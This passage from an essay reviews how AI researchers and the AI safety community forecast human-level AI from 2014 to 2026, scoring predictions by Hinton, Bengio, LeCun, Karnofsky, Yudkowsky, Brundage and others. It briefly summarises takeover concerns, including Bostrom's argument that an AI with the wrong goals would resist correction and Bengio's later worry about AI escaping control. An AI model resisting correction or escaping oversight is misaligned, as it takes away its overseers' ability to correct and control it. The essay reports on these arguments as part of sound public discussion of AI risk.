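### Ford's 18 guesses

Ford asked everyone for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Five people declined, and the other 18 gave an average of 2099. Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks let him print their names. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. When the book came out, Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense", according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018).

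The average describes the group's views poorly. Four people gave dates from 2029 to 2040, and the other 14 gave dates from 2068 onwards. The median was 2093, and without the four latest guesses the average would fall to 2076. Eight of the 18 guesses were exactly 50, 100 or 150 years from 2018, which suggests that many people picked a round number rather than working one out.

Ford called the survey "very informal" and noted that it was more pessimistic than most others. It included several sceptics about deep learning, such as Brooks, Marcus and Etzioni, but also Kurzweil and Hassabis. The interviews are more useful than the survey results because in them people explained what they thought AI still lacked.

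### What the three thought was missing in 2018

Hinton did not like the question. He doubted that anyone would build a single general-purpose machine like the android in Star Trek. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while remaining much worse at others, and thought reasoning would come late. When Ford pressed him by suggesting the two-hour conversation, Hinton answered 10 to 100 years, with a very small chance before the end of the next decade. He said that he and Hassabis had different predictions.

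LeCun wanted machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do when they learn in their first months that hidden objects still exist and unsupported ones fall. He thought it would probably take ten years to give machines this ability and put it to use. He compared this step to the first mountain in a range, with an unknown number of others behind it, which is why he thought human-level AI could take 50 or 100 years.

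Bengio used the same image, with hills, but concluded that it was "useless to guess a date because we have no clue". Progress had often surprised him before. In 2014 his group got a neural network to write captions for photographs, and he told Ford that a year earlier he would have said it couldn't be done in that time. The New Yorker reports that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that describing images would need at least twenty more years of research, and that Google announced a program that did it a month later. Bengio also listed speech recognition, translation and AlphaGo among the advances researchers had not expected. In all these cases progress came sooner than expected, which was a reason to expect human-level AI earlier as well as to distrust forecasts.

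Hinton explained to Ford that a network can learn by predicting the next word of a text, which requires no human labelling because the text already contains the right answer. Today's language models are built on this method, as was the first GPT, which OpenAI published in June 2018, while Ford was still interviewing people. Yet Hinton thought it would be "quite a long time" before neural networks reasoned as well as people.

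### Hinton's comparison of brains and computers

Hinton had spent his career trying to make computers learn more like brains because he assumed brains learned better. In February 2023 he had what TIME calls a "slow eureka moment" and began to think that the digital method might already be better. He left Google that May so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

One of his reasons was that digital systems can share what they learn. Suppose 1,000 copies of a network each read a different page and work out how their weights should change. Averaging those changes and applying the result to every copy lets each one learn from all 1,000 pages. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to pass on knowledge slowly through words and examples. MIT Sloan's account of his argument compares an AI model to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices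 trends that a doctor who has seen a thousand would miss.

The other reason was how much knowledge the models stored for their size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models of the time had perhaps a trillion. But the models stored far more facts than any person knows, so Hinton suspected that their learning algorithm was better than the brain's. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) also reports this argument. Hinton was impressed, too, that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny.

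The first argument is stronger than the second. A model knows so much partly because it has read thousands of times more than anyone could in a lifetime. In 2015 Andrew Ng had used this to argue that people must learn by a much better algorithm than computers do. Both men may be right. A person lives for about 10⁹ seconds and has about 10¹⁴ connections, or 100,000 for every second of experience. The brain therefore has to learn a lot from little data, while a large language model, with several words of training text for each connection, has to fit a lot of data into few connections. Which algorithm is better depends on whether data or connections are scarce, and in 2023 data was not very scarce for a company that could train on the whole internet.

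Hinton had known for years that AI systems could share what they learned by copying connection strengths. He told Martin Ford in 2018 that people can't do this ("there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths"), and that communities of AI systems would learn from more data than any single one could. He seems to have given this advantage more weight in 2023, after seeing what language models could do.

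### How far Hinton's dates moved

Hinton gave several figures that spring. In March he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might be "20 years or less", according to Futurism. On 3 May he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, which Improve the News' *Geoffrey Hinton* also lists. Musto reports that he then told NPR it was "maybe only five years" away. These figures are compatible, but a report that quoted only one of them could give either five years or twenty.

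Hinton also gave different accounts of his earlier views. In Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, his earlier estimate is "30 to 50 years or even longer". In 2015 he had said no sooner than 2070, which was at least 55 years away. His forecast had therefore moved further than his account to CBS suggests.

Converting the ranges to calendar years gives a different picture:

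| When he gave it | Range | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 to 100 years | 2028 to 2118 |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |

The early end of Hinton's range has hardly moved since 2018. Nearly all of the change came from dropping the 75 years at the far end. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* calls the 2025 forecast "a significant acceleration", but that forecast's range falls a year later than the 2023 range. Better evidence of acceleration is that in 2025 he saw a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, whereas in March 2023 he had talked of general-purpose AI in twenty years or less.

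Hinton has since become more worried about how little time is left. He told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that the extra money and people going into AI would bring superintelligence even sooner than he had expected. In October 2026 he thought that governments might have only a year or two left to prepare, which is a deadline for regulation rather than a date for superintelligence (Huxiu, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). In the same interview he said he had given GPT a thirty-year-old idea of his for an algorithm, and it had designed and run experiments in minutes that would once have taken a week. A month later, he said in a Toronto lecture that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

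It is too early to judge the ranges, but some of Hinton's more specific expectations can now be checked. He correctly predicted in 2018 that AI would be very uneven, but he was wrong that reasoning would be one of the last things it did well, since AI was proving famous theorems by 2026. The "very small" chance he gave of a machine passing for human before the end of the next decade looks too low. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was playing a character. Those conversations lasted only five minutes, though, and Ford had asked about a two-hour conversation.

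Hinton has also expected progress too soon. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists. LeCun told Ford that better image analysis would change radiologists' jobs without putting them out of work, which has been more accurate.

### Bengio's change of mind

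In 2018 Bengio told Ford that scenarios in which AI escapes human control were "not compatible with how we build AI right now" and were science fiction as far as he was concerned. He added that things might be different in a few decades, but he had no idea whether they would be. He thought autonomous weapons, manipulative advertising and biased data deserved more attention.

ChatGPT led Bengio to revise his forecast over the winter of 2022–23. He had expected a machine that could converse so well to be much further away. He had also told Ford that the main work ahead was to build reasoning and planning on top of what neural networks already did. If language was largely solved, that might be most of what was left. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In August he wrote that he had revised his estimate for human-level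 AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio's 90% confidence is hard to justify. It left only a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive before 2028 or after 2043. The survey of AI researchers two months later had a median of 2047, which is after his whole range, so Carl Shulman's 2009 objection to Shane Legg's confidence applies here too. Hinton gave the same range but said he had little confidence in it, which seems more reasonable.

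Bengio, explaining why he changed his mind, wrote that he had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years but had not taken them to heart because it was painful to think that his own work might do harm. He also thought about his grandson, who would still be a child when human-level AI arrived if the shorter estimate was right.

Bengio has kept to short timelines since. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. That October he told the Wall Street Journal that the greatest risks could very plausibly come in five to ten years, and that people should act with urgency in case they came in only three. His forecast for 2028 to 2043 can't be judged yet, but he was right to tell Ford that human-level AI would not come in the next few years.

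### Why LeCun thought language models were not enough

LeCun thought the same language models still lacked what AI had been missing in 2018. He told Ford that language was a by-product of intelligence, and that orangutans understand the world well without it. In his view, a system trained only on text can't learn most of what a child or an ape knows.

He later supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of 2024 had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, less than a fiftieth as much. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind also develop common sense, from much less data.

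His other well-known argument was that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Newer models often correct their own mistakes and can run programs to check their work, which is how they complete tasks that take people many hours.

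LeCun proposed building a "world model", a system that predicts the results of a machine's actions. The machine could use these predictions to compare several plans and choose the best. A system can't predict every pixel of a video, because nobody can know how each leaf on a tree will move, so LeCun's networks learn to predict a simplified description of the scene that leaves out such details.

LeCun made a testable claim in a podcast in January 2022. He said that if you push a table, anything on it moves too, and that no text explains this because it is too obvious. He thought that even a distant successor to GPT-3 would not learn it from text, but ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. His view of physical skills has held up better. He had said that a machine needs to understand the physical world to act in it, and household robots still failed at most chores in 2026.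 Physical skills remain the area where AI is furthest behind people.

LeCun changed his forecast substantially while keeping his opinion of language models. In October 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years, if not a decade, which he said was not very different from Sam Altman's prediction. He added that it could take much longer, because it nearly always does. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and started AMI Labs to build world models.

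### Sutton and Schmidhuber

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the method AlphaGo used to improve through self-play, and later wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay on the power of general methods that use more computation. His 2015 forecast gave a 65% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2030, but it also gave a 25% chance to a period that Hinton had ruled out. In talks from around that time, Sutton put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%.

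Richard Sutton did not expect language models to lead to human-level AI, and still doesn't. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that they were a dead end because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He agrees with LeCun about the models' limits, but his date for human-level AI was decades earlier than the one LeCun gave in 2018. Someone who thinks the current method is inadequate can still forecast an early date if they expect researchers to find a better one.

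Schmidhuber, who co-invented a kind of neural network widely used for speech and translation before the Transformer, based his date of 2040 on an unusual reading of history. He listed what he considered the most important events and found that the time from each one to 2040 was about half the time from the previous one. The Renaissance came roughly 640 years before 2040, the start of the industrial revolution 320, and cheap electricity and the car 160. If the pattern holds, the intervals shrink to zero in 2040, and he thought machines smarter than people might be the reason.

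The obvious objection is that anyone choosing the events can produce the pattern. Schmidhuber raised a version of it himself, suggesting that people may simply remember recent history in more detail, so that important events always seem to crowd towards the present. A historian in 1500 might have found a similar acceleration. His date may turn out to be right, but the method gives little reason to believe it. (He has long expected machines to overtake people, and told the Guardian in 2023 that this was inevitable and nothing to fear.)

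### Why the forecasts moved

Hinton and Bengio say that new evidence changed their minds, and the timing supports them. Both revised their forecasts within months of ChatGPT's release, and both had been wrong about how soon neural networks would converse and reason. But the evidence had been building before then. In June 2020 Hinton joked on Twitter that, judging by GPT-3, the answer to life, the universe and everything was just 4.398 trillion parameters. He had noticed the trend but did not publicly shorten his forecast for almost three years.

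An earlier reluctance to give dates explains less, since Hinton and LeCun both gave Ford a range when he asked. Bengio refused, but he later described his old view as "decades to centuries", which suggests that he had an estimate all along. The estimate was vague enough that "we have no clue" was a fair answer, but because he hadn't given it, nobody could see how much his view had changed until he described it.

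Bengio's priorities changed along with his forecasts. In 2018 he thought talk of AI takeover distracted people from real problems, but since 2023 he has spent much of his time trying to prevent such a takeover. Hinton was already concerned in 2015, when he told The New Yorker that "there is not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. According to Field, he made almost the same remark in Toronto in November 2026. He told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses rather than ultra-intelligent machines, mainly because he thought those machines were far away.

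LeCun now expects human-level AI sooner, but he has not become more worried about it. He told Ford that worrying about control was like worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the engine, and he still dismisses fears of a takeover. The comparison is weaker now that he estimates human-level AI is perhaps a decade away than it was when he expected it to take 50 or 100 years.

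## How the AI safety community estimated timelines from 2014 to 2019

At least in public, the people who worried most about advanced AI were hardly surer of its date than Hinton or Bengio. There were few of them, and most of their organizations were small. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) by the charity evaluator GiveWell. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace ran, was smaller still. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, had far more money and mostly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* that it had $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety, so its staff's beliefs about dates could affect which research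 happened.

### Bostrom's argument without a date

Bostrom gave dates only in passing in *Superintelligence* (2014). He saw a fairly sizeable chance of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century, and some chance of its coming much sooner or much later. He thought the respondents to his survey with Müller gave too little probability to late arrival, and that even a 10% chance of no such machine by 2100 was too low. His most checkable forecast was that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. That forecast was about eight years too late.

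The book's main argument is that if people build a machine that is better than they are at nearly all intellectual work, it may improve itself quickly. High intelligence doesn't guarantee goals that people would approve of, and a machine with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, so people would need a reliable way to shape its goals beforehand. The argument doesn't depend on whether the machine arrives in 2040 or 2140. The date matters for deciding when to start work and how much to spend, so grant-makers needed a forecast more than Bostrom did.

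### Karnofsky's one chance in ten

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

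Besides the rough comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then causes a change on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, for roughly what people cost.
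- It could cause such a change directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

By the end of the decade other researchers were taking up the term, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Karnofsky looked at surveys first. He thought the best survey evidence was the answers of the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Their median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and their mean was 2034, both within the 20 years he was forecasting. Interpolating linearly between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 28% chance by 2036 using the medians and about 12% using the means, so his "at least 10%" was a cautious reading. But he gave surveys little weight, because he thought most people answered them without much thought.

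Karnofsky relied more on long conversations with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. (Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic.) With three others, they were compiling a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines couldn't. The list wasn't obviously long, some problems might share a solution, and further work on deep learning might solve many of them. Transformative AI would have looked remote if each problem had clearly needed its own major breakthrough or decades of trial and error. Karnofsky instead saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough. Together, the researchers' estimates suggested a probability of 10% or more.

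Readers could not check any of this because the list was private. The three advisers were Karnofsky's friends, and he admitted that they did not represent the field. Still, his reasoning has held up well. He named unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, as an example of a problem that might slow progress, and language models were soon doing it on a very large scale. As of December 2026, AI does not clearly meet any of his three conditions, but more than nine of his 20 years remain.

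A 10% chance could justify making something a priority under Open Philanthropy's approach of "hits-based giving", which accepts that many grants will fail if a few succeed on a huge scale. Suppose one problem is certain to arise, while another has a 10% chance of arising but would matter 100 times as much. If money helps equally well with both, the unlikely problem deserves 0.1 × 100 = 10 times as much attention. Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% estimate he would probably still have funded work on AI, but would not have ranked it so high.

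In such calculations, a large enough stake can justify almost anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which you hand your wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward, because you can't prove that the chance of getting it is zero. Karnofsky had argued against giving money on that basis. He thought this case was different because his investigation could have lowered his probability estimate and hadn't. A longer list of open problems would have lowered it, for instance, as would more pessimistic advisers. To show that he did not assign 10% to everything, he noted that he put the chance of meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

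### Muehlhauser's two studies

Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, wrote two background studies in 2016. In one, on what people knew about timelines, he showed how much a precise definition of HLMI would have to specify, including numbers that hardly any forecaster had stated. He defined it as a machine that could do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost.

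The usual method was to estimate how much computing a human brain does and work out when a computer could do as much at an affordable price. One answer was that computers already could, for about $3 an hour, and the latest date given was 2087. Muehlhauser gave these answers very little weight, because nobody knew how much computing a brain does and because hardware was probably not the main obstacle. For example, computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home in the wild.

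He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. When he persuaded people that part of their reasoning was wrong, their dates rarely moved, so the reasoning had probably not produced the dates. He acknowledged that this might be true of his own forecast, which was a 70% chance that HLMI would take between 10 and 120 years. He also said he was confident it would not arrive within ten years, so most of the other 30% must have gone to dates after 2136. HLMI did not arrive within those ten years.

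Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, asked whether the field's history of broken promises was a reason to distrust new ones. He found one real period of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973, and even some of its famous examples were weaker than their reputation:

- Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in jobs that involve meeting others face to face.
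- *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald".
- In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly in expert systems, programs that did narrow jobs for businesses. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, at the height of that boom, to warn each other against overselling. The claim that AI researchers had repeatedly and wrongly predicted that human-level AI was near was therefore mostly wrong.

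Muehlhauser also read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research, which people in the field had mostly ignored, and found it largely correct. This raises a problem for Karnofsky's method, because a grant-maker who spent months talking to the brightest young AI researchers in 1965 would probably have come away with dates that were much too early. Karnofsky conceded a substantial chance that he would have believed them.

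### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Many people proposed waiting until AGI was visibly closer. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that it might never look close until it was too late. The argument runs as follows:

1. People often ignore signs of danger when nobody around them reacts. In a 1968 experiment, psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but only three out of eight groups of three did. If the members of a group had acted independently, 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, of groups would have reported it.
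2. What holds people back is the fear of looking foolish. As a passage reprinted in *What's a fire alarm for?* puts it, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.
3. AGI has no such alarm, because researchers have not agreed on any achievement that would mean it was near.
4. Their own sense of how far off it is won't help either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium very unlikely three years before he produced one.
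5. People who wait for a clear sign will therefore act too late or not at all.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) printed the conclusion, in which acting "too late to help much" is the best case for those who wait.

The fourth step is the weakest because Wright and Fermi worked on technologies that did arrive, and nobody collects the cases in which experts said "decades away" and were right. In the 2017 MetaFilter thread *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reader pointed out that AI, by contrast, had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

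Suppose, to use invented numbers, that experts say "decades away" in 80% of cases where a technology is five years off and in 95% of cases where it really is decades off. Someone who starts with a 10% chance that AGI is five years off should lower it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855), or about 8.6%, after hearing experts say it is decades away. The experts' reassurance is thus very weak evidence that AGI is far off. Yudkowsky accepted that it isn't evidence that AGI is near, and he did not claim to know that AGI was imminent.

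Events supported the third step for several years. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at Go or passing a Turing test, and notes that AI reached them without causing general alarm. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and most people carried on as before.

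ChatGPT is the best counterexample. Within six months of its release, Hinton and Bengio were warning the public and governments were discussing the risk of extinction, so it did much of what a fire alarm does. Yudkowsky later said it looked like "the only thing that broke the logjam". ChatGPT came at least four years before AGI, so the prediction that people would normally react only when it was nearly over was too pessimistic. But nobody had named a popular chatbot in advance as the signal, and people still disagree about what ChatGPT meant.

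Oren Etzioni tried to name warning signs of AGI in advance, and called them canaries. A reply in *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that canaries help only if enough time passes between their appearance and AGI. Nobody knows how long that would be.

### Christiano and the scare of 2017

In a late 2016 essay on what he called prosaic AI, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, suggested that a large neural network might reproduce the quick judgements people make without deliberating. With some form of memory and attention added, and with training by imitation and reinforcement learning, it might reach human level without any new idea about how intelligence works. He presented this as plausible, without saying it was likely. He argued that if AGI came soon, it would probably come this way, so safety researchers could start work on the methods they already had.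 This answers Andrew Ng's complaint that nobody could work productively on something so distant.

Language models have since developed much as Christiano described, though they haven't clearly reached AGI. His numerical forecasts were more conservative than his argument suggested. Some years later, he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. AI did win gold by then, so their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71, which are both bad.

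The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill remembers a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued privately that AGI might be only five years away. He described it in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). By his account, the researchers were right that making systems bigger would work but wrong about the date. He also recalled that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people.

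In the same discussion, Toby Ord described an exercise he ran that year at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight staff members, not including Bostrom, each drew a curve showing their probability of AGI over time, without seeing anyone else's. Their curves crossed 50% in 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median was 2034, 27 years earlier than the 2061 in the survey of machine learning researchers that Grace's team published that year. Ord thinks the dates have held up well, though it is too early to judge any of them except 2024.

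In 2017 MIRI also told its supporters that it now saw a higher chance of AGI within the next couple of decades, but it did not publish a probability. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Yudkowsky also made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017 on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect if humanity were wiped out, so Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if people were still alive. Those are even odds, although Yudkowsky said the bet wasn't entirely serious.

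### Brundage's scorecard

Miles Brundage, who had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, took the rarer approach of publishing forecasts for the coming year with a probability on each, then grading them. In early 2016 he had extended the trend in AI's scores on Atari games, where 100% is the score of a professional game tester. He correctly predicted that the best system's median score across the games would be about 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

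His 2017 forecasts were more ambitious. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, counted seven right and four wrong:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 95% | Right |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a match | 90% | Right |
| Median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | Right |
| AI learns Atari from a twentieth of the data an earlier system needed | 70% | Right |
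| Superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game | 70% | Wrong |
| Something really impressive in transfer learning (using skills from one task on another) | 70% | Wrong |
| Median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | Right |
| Mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Right |
| Superhuman play in a set of 3D mazes | 60% | Right |
| AI beats most speech recognition benchmarks | 60% | Wrong |
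| A top-three program in a StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | Wrong |

Brundage got a Brier score of 0.22 (0.21 without a twelfth forecast that he had meant to leave out), slightly better than chance, and commented "Sad!" He was too hard on himself. The eleven probabilities add up to 7.75, so he should have expected about eight correct forecasts, and he got seven. Even a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would average 0.19 on these questions, because most of them were close to toss-ups.

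All four of Brundage's mistaken forecasts were too optimistic about AI. He noticed that he had forecast well when he extended a trend and badly when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. Karnofsky had also relied on a few experts and put little weight on trends, though he was forecasting over a much longer period and had no good trend to use.

The winning Atari system's median score was 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best system with resources comparable to theirs reached only 223%. A trend in scores can therefore continue partly because researchers use more computing power, and it may stop when they can't add more.

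One forecast, which still had a year left, was a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so in December 2018, less than two weeks before the deadline.

### Taylor's charge of a scam

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thought short timelines had more to do with money and status than with evidence. In her July 2019 blog post "The AI Timelines Scam", she described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might speed AGI up. A colleague had told her this was a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

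Taylor argued that forecasts of near dates attract funding. She cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, which was supposed to cost over a billion euros, but nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019. She also cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which led Western governments to fund AI for fear of falling behind. That example is weak because the boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems.

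Some of the argument that followed was about the word "scam". Scott Alexander wrote that month that people should keep the word "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false, rather than use it for honest beliefs distorted by wishful thinking. But Taylor's argument doesn't require deliberate deceit, because if funders favour people who expect AGI soon, those people will get more money and attention even if they are all sincere.

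Researchers also had incentives not to predict AGI soon. Shane Legg remembered fellow researchers rolling their eyes at AGI, and a scientist who predicted it within ten years risked looking like a crank. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared that others would conclude AI was worth racing for and ignore the danger. If the commenter's memory is accurate, at least some of the secrecy came from sincere concern about that danger.

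Keeping these arguments secret was still bad for forecasting. An outsider in 2019 could not tell a good secret argument from a bad one, and people who gave a timeline of five years in 2017 never had to explain themselves in 2022. The same commenter wished that people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Readers can't work out the text from the code, but if the writer later reveals the text, anyone can check that it matches.

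Taylor's suspicion that the dates were too early has generally not held up well. Most forecasters, including many with no connection to AI safety, have moved their dates earlier since 2019.

### Was Open Philanthropy too slow?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite complaint. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AGI too late and underrated the danger, and that these mistakes had determined where funding went. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. The median estimate was 2050.

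| Year | Who | Forecast | Public then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036 | Yes |
| 2017 | Eight staff at the Future of Humanity Institute | Middle estimate 2034 | No |
| 2020 | Cotra | 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 | Yes |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 | Yes |
| 2025 | Karnofsky | Over 50% by about 2031 | Yes |

(Cotra's figures are in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, and Karnofsky's for 2021 in *Where AI forecasting stands today*.)

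Yudkowsky had some support on the dates. A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of its position around 2020. Karnofsky accepted that his old forecasts might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the later change was. Ord's figures are evidence against including Oxford in the charge. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, defended Cotra's date because the report set an extreme standard, AI that speeds up world economic growth tenfold. Barnett still expects AI to meet that standard in about 2045.

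Yudkowsky's evidence about money was weaker. He said that Open Philanthropy staff had told him Cotra's report was typical of the views that would decide MIRI's funding. He also pointed to an essay contest for criticism of Open Philanthropy's views, in which all the prizes went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. Another commenter added that the organisation had considered giving MIRI up to $1.5 million and chose $500,000, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. But that was in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020, the year of Cotra's report.

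Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave the best evidence for the defence. He quoted Karnofsky's 2016 remark that AI would have ranked lower without the 10%. An organisation that planned only for its median date would have spent much less. Karnofsky added that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years were left. He compared himself to a trader, who can protect against several outcomes without knowing which will happen.

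One commenter noted that Cotra's 2020 report predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. The largest run that year probably cost several times the superforecasters' estimate, and may have cost more than $100 million.

Yudkowsky's forecasts are harder to score because he has mostly refused to give dates. He says he replied to Cotra that nobody knew the date, but that if he had to name a direction, Cotra's was too late. A commenter responded that Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan and a 2022 tweet implied a date between 2028 and 2030, and that Cotra's date would be closer if AI able to wipe out humanity arrived after 2037.

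None of this changed Yudkowsky's mind much. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While others shout for everyone to get to the lifeboats, the man announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week, and the passengers relax. Shlegeris replied that the man was also one of the few people preparing for the ship to sink sooner. The comparison holds only if people had been about to act before they heard the forecast. In 2016 hardly anyone outside these groups was preparing for AGI, and for most people who heard it, "at least 10%" within 20 years was a reason to worry more.

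## What OpenAI's founders expected, in public and in private

In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small San Francisco non-profit, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes. OpenAI's founders included Elon Musk; Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet. They said publicly that it was hard to tell when AGI would arrive, but they gave estimates in private emails, where Sutskever's earliest dates fell between 2023 and 2025.

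These emails are public because of a lawsuit. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit's mission. Some emails came out in court filings, and OpenAI published others in its defence.

### What they told the public

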